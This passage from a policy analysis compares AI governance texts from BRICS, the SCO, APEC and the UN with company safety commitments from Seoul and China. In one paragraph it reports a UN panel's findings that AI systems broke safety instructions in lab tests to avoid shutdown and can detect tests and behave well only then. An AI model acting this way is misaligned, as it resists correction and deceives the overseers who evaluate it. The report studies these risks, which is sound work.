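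BRICS leaders adopted the Delhi Declaration by consensus on 12 September, after negotiations over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates (Business Standard, *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*, 2026). AI was probably one of the easier subjects, since the themes of the declaration's AI passage had been in the chair's statement since May.

webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest account of that passage. The leaders wanted more cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy AI, foster AI science and innovation, and mitigate potential risks. The passage mentions risk in only one clause, without an example. Elsewhere the declaration deals with AI in energy grids, health, education and finance. The most practical item is the yearly cyber exercises that BRICS runs in finance, which could be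 useful against AI-assisted attacks on banks. Banks are part of the infrastructure that China's statement as chair in Shanghai had described as under threat two months earlier.

The leaders also committed to implementing the Rio statement, so its guidelines on oversight and AGI still stand. BRICS ministers had made the same commitment in September 2025 (BRICS, 2025), and the Indian chair's statement repeated it in May, as NDTV reported. The Rio statement sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks to any office, so it is hard to know what implementing it would involve.

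The New Delhi declaration draws on two earlier texts. Its passage on intellectual property comes from the Rio text, and the warning about "misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge, heritage, and cultural values" is nearly identical in both. The main AI passage resembles the declaration from India's own AI summit in February. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists that summit's themes, including democratising AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, and science. All four recur in the BRICS passage in slightly different words. BRICS leaders also asked for energy-efficient AI, and the February declaration had called for "efficient" AI.

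India hosted both the February summit and the BRICS summit in the same year, and the BRICS leaders explicitly congratulated it on the February one. This is good evidence that BRICS borrowed from the summit series. But the borrowed language was mostly about access, as the February text had almost nothing on severe risk for India to pass on.

### A declaration in two languages

The Chinese-language abstract of the New Delhi declaration published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, keeps the sentences on the opportunities of AI and the praise for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, but omits India's AI summit and the clause on risk. Any abstract has to omit something, and editors in Beijing would naturally keep praise for a Chinese event.

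One change in the general part of the text is harder to explain by a lack of space. In the English version, printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders hope to build "a brighter shared future for the international community". In Xinhua's Chinese abstract, this becomes a "community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's best-known foreign policy slogan. The abstract also omits the English sentence's commitment to protecting democracy and human rights. Chinese readers therefore see BRICS endorsing China's ideas more warmly than Indian readers do.

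China has now accepted a sentence about promoting and protecting democracy, in a text that lets each country define democracy for itself. This is further evidence that the Seoul leaders' pledge on "democratic values" was not China's only reason for staying out of the Seoul texts.

### The SCO and APEC

SCO leaders issued a statement on AI cooperation at their summit in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, and also covered AI in their general declaration. They affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and promised to reduce risks together and to make AI more secure, reliable, transparent and fair. They also backed a cooperation roadmap that members had agreed on in Chengdu that June.

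The SCO works in Chinese and Russian, which typically use the same word for "safe" and "secure", so "secure" could equally mean "safe". But the SCO originally focused on fighting terrorism, separatism and extremism, so its members may well think of state security before faulty AI models.

APEC leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. It aims to promote growth through innovation, spread AI skills and benefits more widely, and encourage investment in AI infrastructure. China and the United States both joined, although the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement nine months earlier. President Trump had already left South Korea, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took his place. Xi Jinping used the meeting to promote WAICO. China then took over the APEC chair for 2026.

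The APEC text contains no demand for a UN-centred system. The United States would certainly have objected to one, but APEC also rarely deals with the design of international institutions. Taiwan and Hong Kong both belong to APEC, which is why it calls its members economies. A clause on national sovereignty would therefore have been awkward for China even if the United States had not been there.

### With and without the United States

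The two declarations from India's 2026 meetings make a better comparison, because the same government hosted both meetings within seven months. The United States endorsed the February declaration and had no part in the September one.

The February declaration and the BRICS leaders' Rio text both refer to sovereignty. ThePrint notes that the February declaration calls for cooperation that respects national sovereignty, and the United States accepted this because it also wants to make its own AI rules. When the United States takes part, texts seem to omit the UN's claim to a central role and demands that would cost American companies money, such as payment for training data. The February text supports "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas BRICS leaders in Rio had recalled the "fundamental and leading role of governments".

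The word "voluntary" appears often in the February declaration but not in the Rio statement. The omission matters less than it might, because the Rio guidelines are not binding and several defer to "national policies".

Catastrophic risk is missing from both of India's texts and from Rio, so American attendance can't explain its absence.

### States that belong to both camps

Several BRICS members have also signed Western-led texts, and could in principle carry safety norms between the two sides.

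| BRICS member | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | SCO | APEC | WAICO, by end of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ethiopia | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
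| Russia | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| South Africa | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had all endorsed the Seoul ministers' warning about models that "evade human oversight". Little more than a year later they approved the Rio statement, which contains no such warning. Their membership in both groups was evidently not enough to carry the warning into the BRICS text. BRICS works by consensus, and most of its members, including the host, had never endorsed the Seoul text. The summit series had also dropped the subject in Paris five months before Rio, so anyone who raised it would have been defending a position that its sponsors had stopped pressing.

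The Emirates had the most to contribute. They build their own models and host large American computing projects. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were among the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul, but nothing in the Rio statement reflects those commitments.

Brazil probably did carry a norm between venues on a different subject, "information integrity", meaning protection against disinformation. Brazil promoted it as chair of the G20 in 2024, and the phrase appears in both the Paris statement, which Brazil signed, and the Rio statement, issued at a summit Brazil hosted. The UN was also using the phrase, so Brazil may have been passing on a UN norm.

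Indonesia is the only BRICS member that both endorsed the Seoul text and signed the WAICO agreement. It also belongs to APEC, alongside the United States. Indonesia could cite that endorsement to support a proposal for shared testing of dangerous capabilities inside WAICO, though nothing suggests that it has tried.

### Whether BRICS is a bloc on AI

In Rio the leaders said that BRICS countries would "seek to adopt a common, proactive position" on AI. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang et al., 2026) argues that unless BRICS acts collectively, its members will go on adapting to rules that others wrote. The G7 began writing AI rules in 2023, and companies often apply EU rules worldwide because they want access to the European market. There is some evidence that BRICS can act together on AI, since its members agreed about it even when they could not agree about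 a war.

BRICS members' domestic AI rules differ widely. China has binding regulations on generative AI and on labelling AI-generated content. Brazil's Senate passed a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The Indian government's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and advise against a general AI law for now. Saudi Arabia has ethics principles that, according to Zeng and colleagues, emphasise safety and reliability. South Africa had a draft policy by 2026, according to Jiang et al. All eleven members have a national AI strategy or policy document, but these appeared over seven years, starting with China and the United Arab Emirates in 2017.

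Jiang et al. list differences among BRICS members over legislation, dependence on Western technology, the role of the UN and the meaning of AI sovereignty. The disagreement over sovereignty may be the most awkward, because sovereignty is supposed to unite the group. For India, it can mean independence from Chinese as well as American technology. India and the United Arab Emirates both joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain partnership, in early 2026. By the end of July, seven of the eleven BRICS members had signed the WAICO agreement, but India and the Emirates had not.

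*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan 2026), another Fudan University report prepared for the same forum in Shanghai, is more sceptical about joint action. It sorts developing countries into four types by their capabilities and what they want from AI governance. In their classification, India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia pursue technological and regulatory autonomy, most African countries put development first, and ASEAN, to which Indonesia belongs, tries to balance outside rules. BRICS therefore draws its members from at least three of the four types. Cai and Guan doubt that the global South will become a third pole in AI governance soon, and expect loose cooperation on particular issues: affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI in public services.

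The BRICS texts fit that forecast well. They are most specific about access and intellectual property, where members want similar things from richer countries and companies. China is the only member whose developers work near the frontier, so a common rule on dangerous capabilities would mean the other ten governments asking China to restrain its companies.

Cai and Guan's remedy would bring in some safety work by another route. They say the aim should be "not seats at the table but capability provision", which includes enabling developing countries to evaluate models for themselves. They also recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools, an idea similar to one in China's 2025 action plan. BRICS could take this up when China chairs it in 2027, without first settling its arguments about sovereignty.

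## The United Nations: paired resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue

BRICS leaders want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, and China presents WAICO as a complement to it. The UN is the only venue where every government has a seat. In 2024 its members adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, and they have since set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The governments' texts contain little about the most serious dangers of AI, but the panel's first report covers them at length.

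### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

American diplomats led work on the first resolution, 78/265. Their draft of 11 March 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors, not including China. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been seeking China's support since December and her team had taken comments from 120 countries. Developing countries obtained new language on threats to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband. China joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024), and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March.

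China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, also without a vote. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) is about helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to use AI. Razdan reported in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* that the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors.

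| | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Led by | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Testing | Encouraged before deployment | None |
| Incidents | Ways for users and outsiders to report them | None |
| Labels on AI content | Encouraged "where technically feasible and appropriate" | None |
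| Human rights | States should stop using systems that cannot comply | States must respect them |
| Help for poorer countries | Finance, training, technology transfer | The same, plus joint laboratories and training centres |
| Business conditions | No comparable clause | "Fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Even the American text is weak on safety. The Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI, including by "encouraging effective measures" for testing, but does not require any tests. Human oversight includes, for example, letting a person review an automated decision. The nearest mention of severe harm is a reference to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The United States had endorsed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm and problems of control less than five months earlier, but it did not get, and may not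 have sought, a similar warning from the whole UN.

China gave up nothing by co-sponsoring the resolution. Its clause on labels, for instance, came more than a year after China's binding rules on deep synthesis took effect.

### An exchange of norms or of favours

The Chinese drafters certainly worked from the American text. They cited it by number and opened their first operative clause with the same words. The strongest evidence is that they copied its definition of trustworthy AI with a grammatical error intact, a missing subject before "are such that they are human-centric."

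But the drafters borrowed very little that would require a precaution. The American text lists discrimination, disinformation, invasions of privacy, accidents and malicious actors among the harms that badly made or misused AI could cause. The same passage in the Chinese text ends with "potential risks and challenges". The drafters also cut "privacy preserving" from the definition and left out all the clauses on testing and incident reports. The Chinese text therefore uses the label "safe, secure and trustworthy" without the measures that gave it some meaning in the American text.

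Norms hardly moved the other way. The American text already contained a long clause on help for developing countries, which reflected those countries' influence more than China's. In July the United States accepted the call for a non-discriminatory business environment, although ten days earlier its Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked the proposed rule on the day of the vote, saying it did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Treasury issued the final rule that October.

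China did not get everything it wanted either. Fu told reporters that China hoped to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The adopted text gives the UN "an important role to play" in capacity building, and a "central and coordinating role" only in development cooperation.

This looks more like an exchange of favours than of norms, since each government endorsed a text that required nothing new of it. The two governments need not have struck an explicit bargain. Refusing would have set either power against more than a hundred developing countries, and each could describe the other's resolution as an extension of its own policy. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that Fu called the two texts complementary, and that a spokesman for the American mission said the Chinese one fitted the vision the United States had set out in March.

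### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. Some people at the UN had hoped for more, and in 2023 Guterres had suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Devex reported that his own advisory body considered this premature and that the Biden administration was discouraging the UN's ambitions, so American reluctance about new UN bodies for AI predates President Trump's return to office.

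The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Negotiators had taken eleven months to settle the details.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Every year they must write a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it. The experts may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects.

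The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's report and share experience. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is first on its list of seven subjects, but the overall purpose the Assembly gave the Dialogue is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiated result.

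Neither body may deal with military AI. The wording of this limit changed over several drafts in the summer of 2025. An early June version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentions the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. The next draft of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) repeats the non-military clause in China's resolution almost word for word. By 17 July, the fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) had extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

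A phrase from a Chinese-led text thus entered the rules of a UN institution, more because of how the UN works than because of Chinese influence. Delegations tend to reuse a phrase that has once passed without objection, because they don't have to negotiate it again. The same habit has kept "safe, secure and trustworthy" in use, and it would help anyone who got a stronger safety clause adopted even once.

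Civilian and military AI are hard to separate in practice. In its first report, the panel discusses at length commercial models that find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Armed forces and criminals could both use these models.

### Choosing the forty, and the American vote against them

Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly had told him to look for expertise first and to balance regions and sexes. No country or employer could have more than two members, UN staff could not serve, and every candidate had to declare conflicts of interest. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and 34 other countries have one. Governments could nominate people, but Guterres drew up the list and the Assembly voted on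 it as a whole.

The General Assembly voted to appoint the panel on 12 February 2026, after the United States requested a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

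The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind", an argument China has used for years to resist outside influence over its internet. She also argued that the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the panel is a committee of scientists with no power to regulate, and the United States had let the resolution that created it pass without a vote six months earlier.

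On the same occasion, China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and a management post at a state-owned bank.

The United States has not ruled out all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports a State Department official's view that international efforts had too often promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for surveillance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the administration's alternative of setting standards in practice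 by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

### What the panel reported

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can do to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might behave well only during tests.

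The members also say that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by February 2025, but well over a year after that date, the UN's scientists reported that shared thresholds were still lacking.

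The panel is less enthusiastic about open models than the BRICS leaders but less worried than some safety researchers. It agrees that a country can run a downloadable model on its own computers, keep sensitive data at home and never lose access. But it rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model as "almost none", because anyone can retrain it and remove the safeguards. It says developers of closed models have the most control, though it calls that control "currently insufficient".

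The panel also gives poorer countries their own reasons to care about safety. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and filters designed for American users may miss fraud that uses East African mobile payments. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel suggests national and regional safety institutes as one remedy, which would count as both capacity building and a safety measure.

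A yearly report can quickly go out of date in this field. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November METR, an American organisation that measures AI capabilities, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The panel's members acknowledge the general problem, which they call an "evidence dilemma": governments need solid evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may get it only after the chance to act has passed.

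### Bengio's two reports

The first *International AI Safety Report* had used the distinctive phrase "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. At least four other panel members also worked on the safety report. Balaraman Ravindran contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Hoda Heidari helped to write the first, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on it.

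The two documents overlap heavily on misuse and loss of control. The second safety report is organised around eight risks, while the UN panel had a much wider mandate.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | One of the eight risks | Yes, especially for AI agents |
| Cyberattacks | One of the eight | Yes, with a long case study |
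| Biological and chemical weapons | One of the eight | Brief |
| Deepfakes, fraud and abuse | One of the eight | Yes, with most attention to women and children |
| Influence and manipulation | One of the eight | Yes, including effects on elections |
| Unreliable systems | One of the eight | Yes |
| Jobs | One of the eight | Yes |
| Human autonomy | One of the eight | Yes, including emotional dependence on chatbots |
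| Unequal capacity to build and govern AI | Not among the eight | A central theme |
| Environment | Not among the eight | Yes |
| Children's rights | Not among the eight | Yes |

The clearest route so far from the summit series to the UN is through the chair of the safety report. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the report, and its chair went on to lead the UN panel, bringing a phrase and a set of hazards from the report with him. As a result, a document that every UN member received includes loss of control, which the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations left out.

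Bengio's role can explain only part of the overlap between the two reports. Both groups were summarising the same research, so any competent panel would have found most of the same risks. He was also one of 40 members of the UN panel, who describe their text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. The extra subjects in that text suggest that the others did not simply adopt his list. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July dialogue that Brookings helped to run thought the two reports had helped different forums converge on the same risks. The participants also noticed the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk in Chinese AI law.

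A description of dangers travelled between the venues, but it is not yet a norm. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel says that coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, but it proposes no standards, and no government has to accept its findings. The US government is now outside both efforts, having declined to back the second safety report and voted against the panel, although American scientists take part in the panel. Chinese scientists have contributed to both efforts with their government's support.

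### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum, Carli, Ericson and Titareva argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. In the report, the panel says its members had full discretion over the content and represent neither their governments nor their employers.

The panel's rules give some support to both sides. Members must declare conflicts of interest throughout their terms, and governments cannot change the panel's findings.

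On the other hand, one official, Guterres, drew up the list of members, and he had been campaigning for global AI governance since before the panel existed. At the launch he told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported, a political message that the panel itself had been careful not to give. The panel's funding is also a concern, because the Assembly invited companies and foundations, as well as states, to make voluntary contributions. The Assembly requires these contributions to be public, which lets outsiders look for influence but does not prevent it.

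Declaring the panel independent can't settle whether it is. Published rules on how members choose evidence and record dissent, which Britain had asked for in February, would give critics something to check. The panel's first full report, due in 2027, will be a better test than the preliminary one, which was produced in under five months.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first full session of the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Over the previous six months the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

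This result suggests that official texts on AI cover access far more than severe risk because most governments want them to. If so, neither Chinese diplomacy nor American indifference is needed to explain the pattern. More than two-thirds of UN members belong to the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, so a count of governments will favour what those countries need.

The ranking is limited evidence, though, because people and organisations chose whether to write in, and those worried about AI had more reason than most to do so. Ranking capacity building first is also compatible with wanting strong safety rules, and several developing countries had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul warnings.

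The main powers stressed different priorities. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China had already said, when the Assembly appointed the panel, that its priority was capacity building, with attention to the needs of countries at different stages of development.

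The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, made a more specific proposal that week at the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency was holding in the same city. It launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate large models. Experts at Wuzhen had recommended joint testing eight months earlier. The initiative is voluntary, and shared benchmarks can measure a model's usefulness as easily as its danger. Still, it brought a Chinese offer on evaluation to a UN audience in a year when the Chinese chair's statement in Shanghai included nothing like the testing systems in China's earlier texts.

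Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The co-chairs concluded that building human rights into AI governance would take practical work rather than more declarations.

At the Brookings dialogue two weeks later, several participants called Geneva a partial success. They thought the panel's report had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity building, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027, unless the Assembly renews it.

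### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal goes well beyond anything the Assembly has authorised. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy or the Dialogue to negotiate rules, so neither could provide that oversight without a new mandate.

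The "common understandings" are due in 2027, and the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens that September. This timing makes a framework slightly easier to achieve, because governments that wanted one could use the common understandings as a draft and adopt it at the review. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

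Britain's planned Manchester Compact has a similar aim but would go through the G20, whose twenty or so members can agree more easily than the UN's 193. The General Assembly could later adopt language from a G20 text, but if the G20 failed to agree on one, the UN would be unlikely to do better.

American policy is the largest obstacle in either forum. The United States rejects global governance of AI and voted against a scientific panel, so it is unlikely to accept international oversight of its companies within twelve months. The State Department's interest in "real-world harms" leaves room for a narrower agreement. Participants in the Brookings dialogue said the United States and China might work together on responding to incidents that involve open models and on reporting AI risks that could spread through the financial system. An agreement on those two subjects would be far less than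 Guterres asked for, but it would give governments a specific duty, which neither of the 2024 resolutions did.

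## Company safety frameworks: from the Seoul commitments to Chinese developers

Companies accepted specific duties sooner than governments did. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not control. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed their own safety commitments. These two texts allow a closer test of whether safety norms spread than any pair of government declarations, because they cover the same subject, one company signed both from the start, and the Seoul organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand.

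### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the first signers in its copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others included Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese signer.

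The signers' main promises about frontier models follow a sequence:

1. **Assess the risks** throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. **Set thresholds** at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and give specific examples of such situations.
3. **Explain the safeguards** that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
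4. **Decide in advance what to do** if a model reaches a threshold. The company goes on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. **Publish** all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025, and report publicly on how it works in practice.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Governments give input only "as appropriate", and companies may withhold sensitive details from the public. The commitments refer to "severe risks" without naming any, although ministers in Seoul named weapons and loss of human oversight the next day. It should still be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, so a framework too vague to check would not meet the commitments.

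The Seoul organisers were spreading an existing practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first published policies of this type to September 2023, when Anthropic issued one. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. The signers also endorsed a list of "current best practices", such as red-teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses). The list repeats, mostly in the same words, the eight commitments American companies made at the White House in July 2023.

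MLex (2025) reported in February that four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signers, three of them Chinese.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists six commitments and 17 signers. The signers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

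Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is on neither this list nor the Seoul one. In July 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese state engineering centre for industrial security.

The alliance revised its text in July 2025, and the table includes the revision.

| Duty | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
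| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Frontier models | AI models generally, with extra tests for large ones | Same |
| Responsible people | Assigned roles and enough resources | A named leader and specialist teams | Same |
| Risk management | Throughout the life cycle | Throughout the life cycle | Same |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Before each release or update | Same |
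| Thresholds | For severe risks, with examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Same |
| Holding a model back | If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None | None |
| Publication | A safety framework, with updates | Safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | Same |
| Security | Unreleased model weights | Training data, user data and infrastructure | Same |
| Open-source releases | None | "Appropriate safety measures" | Same |
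| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Yes | None | None |
| Labels on AI content | For sound and images | None | None |
| Loss of control | Not named | Research on "uncontrollable elements" | Not named |
| Misuse | "Foreseeable use and misuse" | Not named | Research on misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
| International cooperation | Information sharing | None | Exchange of experience and best practice |

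The two texts set similar organisational duties, and a company that had set up a safety team, tested its models before release and described their limits would have met much of both. But in Seoul, companies promised to test for severe and novel threats, while the Chinese signers gave priority to reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Tests of reliability in those five fields could miss a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

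The Chinese signers did not promise to withhold any model. Their "baselines" are the nearest thing to a threshold, but each company sets its own, need not publish them, and does not have to act if a model falls short. The clause on open-source releases is new, and it matters more for these companies than it would for OpenAI or Anthropic because many of them release their models as open source. However, it does not specify which measures would be appropriate. The signers also did not promise to label AI content, but this makes no difference because Chinese law already required labels.

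### How much came from Seoul

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that similar commitments and sometimes identical language are good reasons to believe that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. Singer also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. At least some people in the industry therefore knew the foreign text, which satisfies the condition for localisation. Zhipu also signed both documents, which further links them.

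The similar wording is weaker evidence of Seoul's influence than it looks, because the Chinese drafters could have taken it from the White House commitments made ten months earlier. The closest matches are the promises to disclose a model's capabilities and limits and to build AI that addresses society's challenges, which appear in both the White House commitments and the Seoul list of best practices. The Seoul organisers added risk thresholds and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks couldn't be kept below them. The Chinese drafters left out or weakened these additions.

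Singer suggests an economic reason for this: the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and red lines might have seemed too restrictive. Singer also thinks that Beijing often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic project in its own political language, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. The order of signatures gives this some support, since MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese text in December and the stricter Seoul text in February. But the other Chinese signers did not follow them, and neither company had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

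The alliance also had domestic precedents to draw on. Singer notes that its working groups drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that their recommendations became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which runs the alliance's secretariat, issued an AI safety framework in 2022 and lists it among the foundations of *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Company safety promises were therefore familiar in China before Seoul. Most likely, Chinese officials took this domestic practice and drew part of its content from abroad.

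### The revision of July 2025

The academy, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others presented the revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai under the name of China's new AI safety association. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 printed it in both languages in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The drafters added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk settings.

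The revision also dropped the 2024 signers' promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the only reference to loss of control in either version. It therefore moved toward Western concerns about misuse and away from concerns about control. The cut may have been careless editing, since the Chinese government was freely using the language of human control at the time.

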